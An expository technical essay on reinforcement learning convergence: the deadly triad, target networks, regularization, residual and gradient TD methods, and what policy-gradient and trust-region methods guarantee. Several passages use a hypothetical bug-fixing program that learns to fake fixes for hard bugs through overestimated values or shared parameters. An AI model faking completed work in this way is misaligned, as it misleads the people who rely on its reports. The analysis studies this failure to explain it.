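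Replacing the shared parameters with a table restores the maximum-norm contraction. In Baird's star, this would mean deleting w₀. A full table is impossible for 2¹⁰⁰ states, but some approximations are also safe. If every fitted value is an average of targets, as in nearest-neighbour methods or grouping, no fitted value can exceed the largest target. In the two-state example, grouping the states would give both the value 1.8, then 1.62, and so on towards zero. The model with values w and 2w diverged because it could extrapolate to 2.16 from two targets of 1.8. Neural networks and most linear models also extrapolate.

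When full returns replace bootstrapped targets, the targets no longer depend on the value estimates. Every return in the two-state example is zero, so an update at the first state multiplies w by 1 − η, and w shrinks. More generally, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy point out that with λ = 1 the average update is ordinary gradient descent on a weighted squared error, which converges to the best fit for any given weighting.

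Full returns are harder to use with off-policy data, however, because a return collected under another policy measures how good that policy is. The learner can correct for this by weighting each return by the probability of its actions under the evaluated policy, divided by their probability under the policy that collected the data. If the evaluated policy always takes one particular action and the other policy takes it half the time, only one ten-step sequence in 1,024 is usable, and it gets a weight of 1,024. Estimates from so few heavily weighted returns are very noisy.

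A learner can also keep bootstrapping but rely on it less. If it uses an n-step target for the first state, the target is γⁿ × 2w, and w shrinks once γⁿ is below ½. This requires seven steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99.

Learning only from the current policy's own behaviour restores the contraction in the weighted norm. But it rules out replay buffers, logs of other people's work, and learning about the greedy policy while following a more exploratory one, as Q-learning does. The theorem also covers only a fixed policy. If the policy changes in response to the estimates, the weights can keep oscillating even with on-policy data, as in Gordon's chattering example. Other remedies keep all three elements and change the update. Baird and Moore, in *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning*, report that residual versions of the standard algorithms converge if the distribution of training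 data stays fixed.

If the designer of the bug-fixing program trains a network with Q-learning on a log of human engineers fixing old bugs, all three elements are present. The dominance argument then depends on the estimates being accurate enough to rank two actions whose values differ by 0.3 in a hard session. Suppose the network overestimates the value of faking a fix by 0.01, has no such error for real fixes, and the error grows by 8% with each update, as w did in the two-state example. After 45 updates the error exceeds 0.3, and the greedy policy fakes fixes for hard bugs even though the reward function is correct in every state.

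### Divergence on the policy's own data

The on-policy guarantee depends on the model being linear. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear model that diverges even though the data come from the policy being evaluated. Their example has three states, zero rewards and one parameter θ. The three estimated values always add up to zero, so they can be drawn as a point on a plane. As θ increases, the point spirals outwards around the origin, where the true values lie.

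Suppose the three states form a ring, and at each step the process stays where it is or moves to the next state with equal probability. All states are then equally common in on-policy data, so the weighted norm is proportional to ordinary distance on the plane. With γ = 0.9, each backup rotates any point on the plane by 60° around the origin and reduces its distance from the origin to 45% of what it was, which brings the values closer to the truth.

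But the learner can only move along the spiral. Suppose the spiral winds in the same direction as the backup rotates, and its distance from the origin is proportional to e^(εθ) for a small positive ε. The learner changes θ in whichever direction points towards the target. Working out that direction gives a change in θ proportional to

0.45 sin 60° − ε(1 − 0.45 cos 60°) ≈ 0.39 − 0.78ε

This is positive whenever ε is below about 0.5. The learner has to increase θ to follow the rotation, which also moves it outwards. The target is always rotated ahead of it by the same angle, so θ keeps rising and the values grow without bound.

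In a linear model with one parameter, the representable points form a straight line through the origin, and a target closer to the origin also projects to a closer point. This is not guaranteed when the set of representable values is curved. Kang adds that a nonlinear model may have several closest fits to the same targets, so the projection may not be well defined.

In 1997, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their spiral example somewhat contrived and presented it as a warning rather than an argument against nonlinear models. They left open whether neural networks could diverge in the same way.

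## Do deep networks diverge in practice, and what do the remedies guarantee?

Deep Q-learning combines all three parts of the deadly triad, yet the original DQN agent learned to play many Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic test of how often such agents diverge. No agent's value estimates grew without bound, but many rose far above any return the agent could achieve.

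### The Atari test

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 games. They tested 336 settings on each game, varying the kind of bootstrapped target, the number of rewards counted before bootstrapping, the size of the network, and how strongly the replay buffer favoured transitions with large errors. They ran each setting three times per game, for a total of 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames each.

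The agents clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so true values had to lie between −100 and 100, since 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues called it soft divergence when an estimate fell outside this range. The table shows the share of runs in which this happened.

| Comparison | Plain Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| All settings | 61% | about 10% |
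| Bootstrapping after 1 step, then after 10 | 94%, then 21% | also fell |
| Small network, then larger | 53%, then 67% | about 10% at every size |
| Uniform replay, then strongly prioritized | 52%, then 77% | 2%, then 23% |

Plain Q-learning bases its target on the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher of the two averages 0.5. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and valuing it with another. It also takes the value from the older target network, so an update can't immediately raise its own target. A variant that reduced the bias but took its values from the current network had a divergence rate of 33%, so both changes seem to help.

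Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. With plain Q-learning, they found the opposite.

Many estimates passed a million and then fell back below 100. A small change to the two-state example produces the same pattern. Let the two values be w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), where the learner adjusts u as well as w. If γ = 0.9 and the learner updates both states equally often, the average changes are proportional to

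Δw ∝ (0.4 + 0.3u − 0.2u²)w and Δu ∝ (0.6 − 0.2u)w²

Starting from u = 0, w grows as before, but a large w pushes u up towards 3. Once u passes about 2.35, the ratio between the two values has fallen from 2 to about 1.3, so an update in the first state raises its own target less, and w shrinks to zero.

Runs that avoided soft divergence scored well more often. But some plain Q-learning runs played reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The best single setting even used plain Q-learning targets, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

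### Freezing the targets

A target network keeps the targets fixed between refreshes, so the learner is solving an ordinary regression problem. If it fits the targets as closely as it can before each refresh, one refresh amounts to one backup followed by one projection. The estimates still diverge in the original two-state example with equal data, though more slowly, but they converge in Baird's star, where the model can fit any targets.

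*Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear models with more parameters than there are distinct state-action pairs in the data. Such a model can fit every target exactly. The learner converges if it updates its target network rarely enough and the data either cover every state-action pair or consist of complete episodes. Neither the extra parameters nor the target network suffices alone. On Baird's problem, the large model diverged without a target network, but with one it converged faster than the residual and gradient methods described below.

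Che and colleagues found only one easily checked condition that makes the large model safe without a target network. The states must be equally common, and their feature vectors must have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. Under this condition the learner cannot generalize between states, so it is effectively tabular.

The coverage condition is also demanding. Suppose the features are (1, 0) in the first state and (2, 1) in the second, and the data contain only the transition from the first state to the second, so the model has two weights for one recorded transition. If the second weight starts at zero, it stays there, and each refresh multiplies the first by 1.8. Data covering every state-action pair would prevent this, but for the 10-by-10 picture with four actions, the model would then need more than 5 × 10³⁰ parameters, as many as the entries in the table it was meant to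 replace.

A log of human engineers who never fake a fix has a similar gap. The Q-learning target uses the higher of the next session's values for fixing and faking, but no entry in the log corrects the value for faking.

For nonlinear models trained on off-policy data, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) prove convergence in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, given mild regularity conditions and a well-tuned refresh rate. Che and colleagues point out that the conditions in that analysis fail for some mixes of data. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, they fail when at least a third of the updates are in the first state.

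Target networks also have practical drawbacks. Gallici, Fellows and Ellis (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, note that delayed targets increase the amount of data needed for learning. In tests with neural networks, *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) found that target networks made Q-learning worse on the tasks it used. Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, argue that a target network implicitly penalizes changes in the value function, and that this penalty is hard to tune. They replaced the target network with an explicit penalty and report better performance from less data.

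Normalization is another possible substitute. It rescales a layer's vector of activities to the same length in every state. In the two-state example, this would turn the features 1 and 2 into 1 and 1, and the estimates would shrink to zero. But equal lengths do not prevent divergence in general. In Baird's star, the feature vectors have length √5 in all six states, and the estimates still diverge.

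### A penalty that settles on the worse policy

Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, combined a slowly changing target network with ridge regularization, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. They proved that several linear off-policy methods then converge, including a version of Q-learning whose behaviour changes as it learns. Their proof requires the features to be small relative to the penalty and the weights to be confined to a large ball. They left neural networks to future work.

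On Baird's problem, their methods converged even without the penalty, while standard methods diverged even with a mild one.

Convergence does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose that in the first of the two states the learner can stop for a reward of 0, or go on to the second state for a reward of −0.8. The second state gives a reward of 0.2 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the second state is worth 2, so going on is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1, which is better than stopping. The model stores the value of stopping separately and represents the value of going on as w and the value of the second state as 2w, so w = 1 is exactly right.

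If the data contain both transitions into the second state equally often, the average update to w is proportional to

0.2w − 0.2 − cw

where c is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, w moves away from 1 unless it starts there. The learner converges only if c is above 0.2, and it then settles at

w = −0.2/(c − 0.2)

which is negative for every such c. At c = 0.3, going on appears to be worth −2, so the program stops. Every penalty strong enough to make the learner converge also makes it choose the worse policy. A target network doesn't change this, because it needs the same minimum penalty and leads to the same w.

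In *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, Manek and Kolter give counterexamples in which regularization does not remove instability or large errors. They observe that it fixes the standard examples of the deadly triad, which may have made it look safer than it is. Che and colleagues cite Manek and Kolter's finding that a regularized solution can be less accurate than setting every weight to zero, which also happens here.

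Data close to the learner's own policy can make such changes unnecessary. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025), which builds on a 2024 proof by Meyn, studies ordinary Q-learning with a linear model and no target network, penalty or replay buffer. The learner mostly favors actions with high estimates but always explores a little. It scales down its preferences as the weights grow, so that larger weights don't make its choices more extreme. With little enough exploration and strong enough preferences, the expected squared size of the weights falls at a known rate to a bounded level.

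In the same paper, the tabular version converges to Q∗, while the linear version only reaches a bounded set. Like Gordon's bounded region for SARSA(0), this guarantee rules out divergence but not a bad policy. The result also doesn't apply to learning from a fixed log, because it assumes the program chooses its own actions.

### Including the moving target in the gradient

Ordinary bootstrapping treats the target as fixed when it computes an update, even though the update also moves the target. Baird's residual gradient method, which he proposed in the same 1995 paper as his star, takes this movement into account:

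w ← w + ηδ[∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)]

In the original two-state example with γ = 0.9, an update at the first state now multiplies w by 1 − 0.64η, and an update at the second multiplies it by 1 − 0.04η. Both shrink w when η is small, so no mix of data from the two states can make it diverge. More generally, as long as the data distribution doesn't change, the method follows the gradient of a fixed quantity, the average squared error δ².

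But learning can be very slow. At γ = 0.99, the factor at the second state is 1 − 0.0004η.

Random transitions cause a further problem. Suppose state A leads with equal probability to B, which ends the episode with a reward of 1, or to C, which ends it with a reward of 0. With no discounting, the true values of A, B and C are ½, 1 and 0. The residual method settles on ½, ¾ and ¼, even with a table. It penalizes every difference between A's value and the value of the state that follows, so it pulls the values of B and C towards each other.

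The method should make the average error at A zero, rather than the error in each sampled transition. The gradient of the squared average error is a product of two averages, and one sample can't estimate both without bias, so the learner needs two independent next states from A, one for each average. A simulator can provide them by running the same step twice, but a log usually records only one next state per visit.

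With shared parameters, the residual method can also converge to a different solution than ordinary bootstrapping, even with two samples. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as the tradeoff for guaranteed convergence. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) says the residual solution is often worse.

### Gradient methods and Baird's problem

Gradient temporal-difference methods avoid the need for two next states by learning a second set of weights, h, that predicts the error δ from the features. One of them, called TDC, uses the update

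w ← w + η[δx(s) − γ(x(s)·h)x(s′)]

The first term is the ordinary linear update, and the second corrects for that update's effect on the target. Because h averages over many transitions, it provides the second factor, which a single transition can't. For linear models, these methods can converge with off-policy data if the two sets of weights learn at suitably different rates.

On Baird's problem, TDC can avoid diverging but makes almost no progress. Yao tried many pairs of step sizes. Some made the estimates oscillate or diverge, and the best pair left an average value error above 2 after 10,000 steps, although every true value is zero.

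Yao traced the delay to the second set of weights. The textbook version of the problem has seven states and eight weights, so h soon predicts the error in every state almost perfectly. Once x(s)·h equals δ, the TDC update is exactly the residual gradient update. The errors in the first six states fall to zero quickly, but in the seventh, which leads back to itself, each update multiplies the error by only

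1 − η(1 − γ)² × 5 = 0.99975

for γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.005. Halving the error takes about 2,800 such updates. The other six values can't become correct before the seventh does, because all of them use it as their target.

Yao also tested a newer method that reuses stored transitions and has one step size. It brought the error close to zero at a steady exponential rate, so Yao calls the problem solved. Results with neural networks suggest that TDC is also slow outside Baird's problem. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* found that the neural-network version of TDC learned very slowly, and that adding a penalty on h made it stable and less sensitive to the step size.

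The model in Baird's problem can represent the true values exactly, so gradient methods settle on the right answer. With even a small approximation error, they can settle far from the true values. If the rewards in the last example change slightly, to −0.89 for going on and 0.21 per step afterwards, the true values become 1 and 2.1, and w ≈ 1.03 represents both to within 0.04. But if 33% of the updates to w come from the first state, the average ordinary update is proportional to −0.0123 − 0.004w, which is zero at w ≈ −3.1. A gradient method would converge there, and the program would again stop when it should go on.

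Zhang and colleagues cite Kolter's 2011 proof that this error can be arbitrarily large when the data come from a sufficiently different policy. They found that a strong enough ridge penalty kept the error bounded in Kolter's two-state problem. The error still rose sharply at a penalty of 0.01 but stayed bounded at 0.02.

### Reweighting the updates

Emphatic temporal-difference methods weight each update by how often the evaluated policy would reach that state from the states in the data, with later visits discounted. In the last example, the second state gets far more weight because a program that reaches it stays there. The first state's share of the total weight falls from 33% to 3.3%, and w settles at about 1.05, close to the best fit.

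To estimate these weights from data, the learner multiplies the previous weight by γ and by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action taken, then adds 1. Suppose the evaluated policy always takes one action and the data policy takes it half the time, so the ratio is 2 or 0. With γ = 0.9, ten matching actions in a row raise a weight of 1 to about 800. The average weight never exceeds 10, but the average squared weight grows without limit.

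Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*, prove that some off-policy linear methods remain stable even when such running products are unbounded and have infinite variance. Their theorem guarantees that the learned parameters stay finite, but the estimates can still be very noisy during training.

### How safe are large networks?

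There is a good case that the deadly triad is a minor problem for large networks. None of the 57,456 Atari runs diverged without bound, and the larger networks achieved the best scores. Double Q-learning with uniform replay showed soft divergence in only 2% of runs. The theorem by Che and colleagues may explain why, since a model that can fit all its targets between refreshes performs something close to value iteration on its data. In Young and Sutton's experiment, going from two hidden units to four avoided the bad policies. On this view, the counterexamples involve models that are too small or learners without ordinary safeguards.

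The Atari results support this only in part. Larger networks scored better, but with plain Q-learning they also showed soft divergence more often. The largest had 512 units in its last hidden layer, so the experiment can't show whether the trend continues in much larger networks. All the agents were close variants of DQN, which was already known to work.

Extra parameters may not keep states separate either. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Value-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Explicit Regularization* (2022) that gradient descent's implicit bias toward simple solutions, which helps in supervised learning, can be harmful when a deep network learns values from a fixed data set. They found that bootstrapping can make a network represent a state-action pair and its successor almost identically, even though it has enough capacity to separate them. Updating the value of the first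 then also changes the value of the second, which is used to compute the target. Penalizing this similarity improved performance and stability on Atari games, simulated control tasks and robotic manipulation.

It is also hard to tell which safeguards explain the success of recent agents. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and Miłoś (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, And Plasticity In Actor-critic*, attribute much of the recent progress in off-policy learning to various regularization methods. They note that researchers often tested these methods on a single set of simulated tasks, and they built more than 60 agents to compare them more widely.

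Soft divergence is also a weak test of accuracy. Values in most Atari games are far below 100, so an estimate of 50 for an action worth 5 would count as stable. An agent can also have a good average score and still rank actions wrongly in states it rarely visits, such as the hard sessions in the bug example.

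## What do policy-gradient methods still guarantee?

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's own parameters θ to raise the average return J, instead of choosing actions by their estimated values. With exact gradients and small enough steps, J rises at every update until the gradient is zero, whether the policy is a table or a network. With a table, these updates also never lower the value of any state, but that second guarantee does not hold when states share parameters, as they do in a network.

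### The gradient of the average return

The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) measures how much the program gains by taking action a once instead of following π. Let d^π(s) now be the discounted share of its time that π spends in state s, with later visits counting for less. The policy-gradient theorem, in the form given by Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, is

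∇J = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d^π(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A^π(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in state s. The sum therefore favours actions with positive advantages, weighted by how often the program visits the state and takes the action. Changing the policy also changes which states the program visits, but the formula contains no derivative of d^π because the action values already include an action's effect on later states. The program can estimate the gradient from its own experience without a model of the environment.

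Suppose the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved in parameter space. A step of size η along the gradient then has an expected gain of η‖∇J‖², and curvature can take back at most half of Lη²‖∇J‖². So

J(θ + η∇J) ≥ J(θ) + η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇J‖²

If the step size η is at most 1/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of ∇J, each gradient step raises the expected return J by at least half of η‖∇J‖². Because J is bounded above, the gradient must shrink to zero. The safe step size can be tiny, however. For a table of action probabilities with two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the step size in a theorem by Agarwal and colleagues is about 0.0003 at γ = 0.9 and 0.00000025 at γ = 0.99.

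Wagner notes in *Optimistic policy iteration and natural actor-critic* that, under mild assumptions, policy-gradient methods using full returns converge with probability 1 to a local optimum for any differentiable policy class, even with noisy gradients. But *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) points out that existing proofs need a bound on ∇log π, which standard neural networks rarely satisfy. For example, if a network multiplies two weights to produce a logit, the logit's slope with respect to one weight is proportional to the other, which can grow without limit. A small enough step still raises J, but no single step size is guaranteed to do so at all weights.

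### What the average return implies for single states

The performance-difference lemma, which Agarwal and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), connects J to individual states. For any two policies π and π′ and any starting state s₀,

V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d^π′(s) Ā(s)

where Ā(s) = Σₐ π′(a|s) A^π(s,a) is the new policy's average advantage in state s, and d^π′ counts visits from s₀.

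To prove it, we follow π′ from s₀. At step t, the advantage of the chosen action is, on average, rₜ + γV^π(sₜ₊₁) − V^π(sₜ). When we add these up with discounting, every V^π term cancels except the one at s₀, leaving the return of π′ minus V^π(s₀). In an easy session of the original bug example, fixing one bug has an advantage of 2.8 − 2 = 0.8 over always faking. With discounting, an advantage of 0.8 at every step adds up to 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, the difference between the values 10 and 2.

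If Ā(s) is at least zero in every state, no state's value falls, which is the policy improvement theorem again. Tabular policy gradient always meets this condition. Suppose the table stores a logit for each state-action pair, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Write x(a) for π(a|s)A^π(s,a). The gradient step adds c·x(a) to each action's logit in state s, where c is never negative and depends on how often the program visits s. The new average advantage has the same sign as

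Σₐ x(a) e^(c·x(a))

Each term is at least x(a), whether x(a) is positive or negative, and the x(a) sum to zero because advantages average to zero under the current policy. So Ā(s) can't be negative. A method that optimizes only average return therefore improves a tabular policy in each state.

When states share parameters, updates for other states also change the logits at s, and Ā(s) can become negative. The ascent inequality then guarantees only that the gains outweigh the losses on average. This happened in the two-state example, where the program learned to game hard bugs while J rose.

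### Why a table reaches the optimum

J is not a concave function of the policy, so gradient ascent could stop at a poor local optimum. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example where this happens even though the policy class contains the optimal policy. There are two states, left and right, and at each step the agent chooses which to be in next. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right costs nothing, and moving costs 2. The policy has one parameter, the probability θ of choosing right, which is the same in both states.

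With γ = 0.9 and equal chances of starting in either state, the average total cost works out as

10.5 + 17.5θ − 27θ²

Always choosing right (θ = 1) has a cost of 1, and always choosing left (θ = 0) has a cost of 10.5. The cost peaks at θ ≈ 0.32, so a learner that starts below that value moves to θ = 0 and stays there, whereas the harm in the earlier two-parameter program was temporary.

A step of policy iteration from θ = 0 produces a policy that one shared probability can't represent. In the right state, staying once and then returning to the old policy costs 9.9, against 11 for moving left. In the left state, staying costs 10 and moving costs 11.9. The improved policy therefore stays in both states. A table could represent this policy, and the right state would then cost nothing, so moving there from the left state would cost only 2.

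Bhandari and Russo prove that gradient methods avoid such traps if the policy class is closed under policy improvement, meaning that it contains the improved version of each of its policies. Their result also requires some regularity conditions and a one-step improvement problem with no poor stationary points. Closure is a stronger requirement than containing the optimal policy but much weaker than containing every policy. For example, linear policies satisfy it for linear systems with quadratic costs. But knowing that a network can represent honest behaviour in every state does not establish that its policy class is closed.

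For a table, the performance-difference lemma leads to an inequality called gradient domination. Let π∗ be an optimal policy and d∗(s) the discounted share of time it spends in s. Applying the lemma to π∗ shows that the current policy's shortfall is at most

1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d∗(s) maxₐ A^π(s,a)

A tabular policy can shift probability towards the best action in each state independently. The total first-order gain from doing this, G, is the same sum with d^π in place of d∗. The shortfall is therefore at most G times the largest ratio d∗(s)/d^π(s). If that ratio is finite and no small change to the policy raises J, then G is zero and the policy is optimal.

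### Why the starting states matter

The ratio becomes infinite if the current policy never visits a state that the optimal policy visits. Such a state contributes nothing to the gradient, however bad the policy is there. The ratio stays finite if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state in training. Bhandari and Russo assume a simulator that can start training this way.

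Without such coverage, the gradient can be almost zero far from the optimum, so even exact gradients can be of little practical use. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each, where training always starts at one end and the only reward is at the other. With H = 600 and γ = 600/601, their theorem implies that a policy that gives the useful action a probability below ¼ in every state has a gradient smaller than 10⁻⁷¹ and a return at least 75 below the optimum.

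With a softmax table, the gradient for each action is also multiplied by that action's probability, so a nearly deterministic policy has almost no gradient, even if it chooses badly. Agarwal and colleagues still prove that exact gradient ascent converges to the optimal value in every state if every state is a possible starting state and the step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8. They give no convergence rate and suspect that convergence can be exponentially slow.

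Adding a penalty that keeps action probabilities away from zero gives a proven convergence rate, but a slow one. In the original bug example, the bound guarantees a policy within 0.1 of the optimum after about 500 billion updates. For the natural policy gradient, the bound is 2,000 updates. This method rescales each step by how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. In a table, the rescaling cancels the effect of visit frequency, so the program learns to handle rare hard bugs as quickly as common easy ones. It would also have prevented the temporary harm in the two-parameter program, because those parameters can adjust the two states independently, but it can't do this when the states share a single parameter.

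### What a restricted policy class costs

Once the policy class is too small to contain every policy, the guarantees include terms for approximation error. Agarwal and colleagues compare several methods. Up to constants, their bounds on the shortfall after many updates are:

| Method | Bound on the shortfall | Error that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate policy iteration | e_max/(1 − γ)² | largest error in any action value |
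| Conservative policy iteration | D·e_avg/(1 − γ)² | average error of the fit |
| Natural policy gradient | √[(κ·e_stat + D·e_approx)/(1 − γ)³] | average squared error of the fit |

Conservative policy iteration mixes a little of the greedy policy into the current one each round. In the last row, e_approx is the error of the best available fit, and e_stat is the extra error from limited data. The factor κ measures how well the training data cover the directions in feature space that the optimal policy needs.

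The mismatch factor D is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often training starts there. If hard bugs make up 1% of training sessions but half of the sessions in use, then D = 50 for performance in use, and an error that looks small in training can matter 50 times as much.

Even the bounds that depend on average errors can be weak. With e_approx = 0.001, D = 10 and unlimited data, the natural-gradient bound is about 3.2 at γ = 0.9, where returns can reach 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 100, the highest possible return, so every policy satisfies it.

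Results for neural policies need strong assumptions too. Bhandari and Russo describe a 2019 proof by Wang and colleagues for very wide two-layer networks, which behave almost like models with a fixed kernel. Eshwar and colleagues note that a 2019 analysis of the trust-region method TRPO by Liu and colleagues assumes the function class contains the exact action values of every policy. More recent work, including a 2023 paper by Alfano and colleagues, instead assumes the error of the value estimates stays below a fixed level throughout training. These guarantees limit the policy's average or smallest shortfall from optimal performance during training. If the assumed error level is large, they do not rule out a policy that oscillates or settles on a poor solution.

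### Limiting the size of each update

The performance-difference lemma weights states by how often the new policy visits them, but the available data come only from the old one. Trust-region methods keep the two policies close so the old data remain relevant.

Let α be the largest amount of probability that an update moves between actions in any state, and let ε be the largest advantage in absolute value. Then

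J(π′) ≥ J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d^π(s) Ā(s) − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)²

The middle term estimates the gain using the states the old policy visits, and the last term is a penalty for the change in those visits. We can derive the penalty by running both policies side by side and making their choices agree as often as possible. They differ with probability at most α at each step, so they have separated by step t with probability at most tα. Ā(s) is at most 2αε in size, so using the old policy's states changes its expected value at step t by at most 2 × 2αε × tα = 4εα²t. The discounted sum of t is γ/(1 − γ)², and multiplying it by 4εα² gives the penalty.

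At γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and α = 0.01, the penalty is 3.96. The estimated gain is at most 2αε/(1 − γ) = 2, so the bound can't guarantee that any update of this size is an improvement. It can do so only when α is below about 0.005 and the estimated gain is close to its maximum.

The lemma also implies that one update can't lower any state's value by more than 2αε/(1 − γ), which is 2 in this example, because Ā(s) is at least −2αε in every state. A series of updates could still lower a state's value much further.

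Conservative policy iteration keeps the most of this theory. It mixes the greedy policy into the current policy with weight α, so the action probabilities in each state change by at most α. But the program has to store every policy in the mixture, and Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably why the method is little used. The method also needs accurate value estimates, though Conservative Reliable Policy Iteration relaxes this requirement.

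TRPO, introduced by Schulman and colleagues in 2015, trains a single network and replaces the penalty with a limit on how far the policy may move. It measures the change by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ, and limits the average over visited states instead of the maximum. The average can stay small even when the policy changes a lot in a rare state. If the limit is 0.01, hard bugs make up 1% of the data, and the policy doesn't change for easy bugs, the KL divergence for hard bugs can reach 1. That is enough to cut the probability of an honest fix from 50% to 3.5% in one update.

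PPO has no such limit in its standard form. For the states and actions in its batch, its training objective gives no further gain for moving an action's probability beyond a set range, usually 20% either way, but an update can still move the probability outside that range.

Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, point out that the estimated gain behind both methods is not itself a lower bound on the true gain, and guarantees improvement only for small steps. They derive an alternative that is a lower bound for steps of any size, provided rewards are not negative:

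J(π′) ≥ J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d^π(s) Σₐ π(a|s) Q^π(s,a) log[π′(a|s)/π(a|s)]

If the sum is positive, J must rise, though the value of a single state can still fall.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested more aggressive policy improvement in a four-room grid world where all states shared the policy's parameters. Raising the action values to a higher power, which gives more weight to the best actions, made the return rise faster at first. But with the standard way of fitting the network to the improved policy, learning settled on a suboptimal policy. Gradually returning to the ordinary update avoided this.

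### Policy gradient against approximate policy iteration

Small steps can also make a learner less sensitive to approximation errors. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) compares policy gradient with approximate policy iteration when both group states in the same way and treat all states in a group alike. Let ε now be the largest difference in an action's value between two states in the same group, over all actions and all policies that respect the grouping.

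Russo proves that wherever policy gradient stops, the policy's shortfall per step, (1 − γ)(V∗ − V^π), is at most 2ε in every state. At such a point, the policy's action in each group of states is the best one on average over the group's visited states, so it is at least as good as any alternative in at least one of them. Because values within the group differ by at most ε, the action is at most 2ε worse than the best action in any other state in the group. The proof requires each group to include a possible starting state.

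For approximate policy iteration, Russo constructs a problem where the shortfall per step stays at or above about γε/(4(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this lower bound is about 25, compared with a limit of 2 for policy gradient.

The problem is a corridor in which moving towards the exit carries no penalty and staying carries a penalty that grows with distance from the exit. Each state has a twin where the penalty for staying is ε smaller, and the learner can't tell the two apart. In the state with the larger penalty, averaging over the twins makes staying look ε/2 better than it is. Moving at once is better than staying for one more step by exactly ε/2, so the two options look equal and the agent breaks the tie by staying. It then incurs the penalty at every step. With 100 positions, the penalty per step at the far end is about 31.5.

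In Russo's simulation, approximate policy iteration found the optimal policy in its second round, then cycled between two bad policies. Policy gradient converged to the optimum. Both methods grouped the states in the same way, so the difference came from how they searched for a policy.

Unlike this version of policy iteration, policy gradient gives more weight to states that the current policy visits and changes the policy gradually. Russo shows that approximate policy iteration with both changes is equivalent to a form of policy gradient, and that it is conservative policy iteration. With the weighting alone, the learner still cycled between bad policies in a modified corridor.

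Choosing actions with probabilities based on estimated values, instead of greedily, doesn't solve the problem either. Wagner proves that a broad class of methods that do this can't settle on an optimal policy unless that policy chooses actions uniformly at random. Otherwise, they may stop oscillating but settle on a suboptimal policy.

Russo's result is unusual because it limits the shortfall in each state even though states share parameters. The limit is useful only when the grouped states are similar. The left-and-right example also groups two states, but their action values differ by up to 2, so the theorem allows a shortfall of 4 per step, while the actual shortfall at the bad local optimum is at most 1.1.

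The proof also relies on changing the policy in one group of states without affecting the others. Russo notes that general linear models don't allow this and suggests that neural networks fall somewhere between linear models and grouped states. He cites studies of ambulance positioning and battery storage in which searching directly for a policy worked better than fitting values, so the advantage may extend beyond grouped states. However, those studies compared overall performance, not the value of each state.

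### The discount factor that many implementations omit

The policy gradient theorem discounts later visits to states, so a decision at step t should have weight γᵗ in the update. At γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would get less than 1% of the weight of one at the start. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) examined eight popular algorithms, including TRPO and PPO, and found that all of them omit this factor. Only one of the eight original papers mentioned the omission.

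Nota and Thomas prove that, for every γ below 1, there are problems where the resulting update isn't the gradient of any function. In their example, the program must choose the right action in two successive states to earn a reward of 1. The states have separate logits θ₁ and θ₂. Without the factor, the expected updates are

F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) and F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

where σ′ is the slope of σ. If these were the two slopes of one function, the derivative of F₁ with respect to θ₂ would equal that of F₂ with respect to θ₁. But the former is γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and the latter is σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). No quantity exists that this update climbs at the steepest rate, so the ascent inequality doesn't apply to it.

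In a softmax table, the omission changes only the weight c of each state's update, not its direction, and the argument for state-by-state improvement holds for any nonnegative weights. In this example both updates are positive, so the program still learns the right actions.

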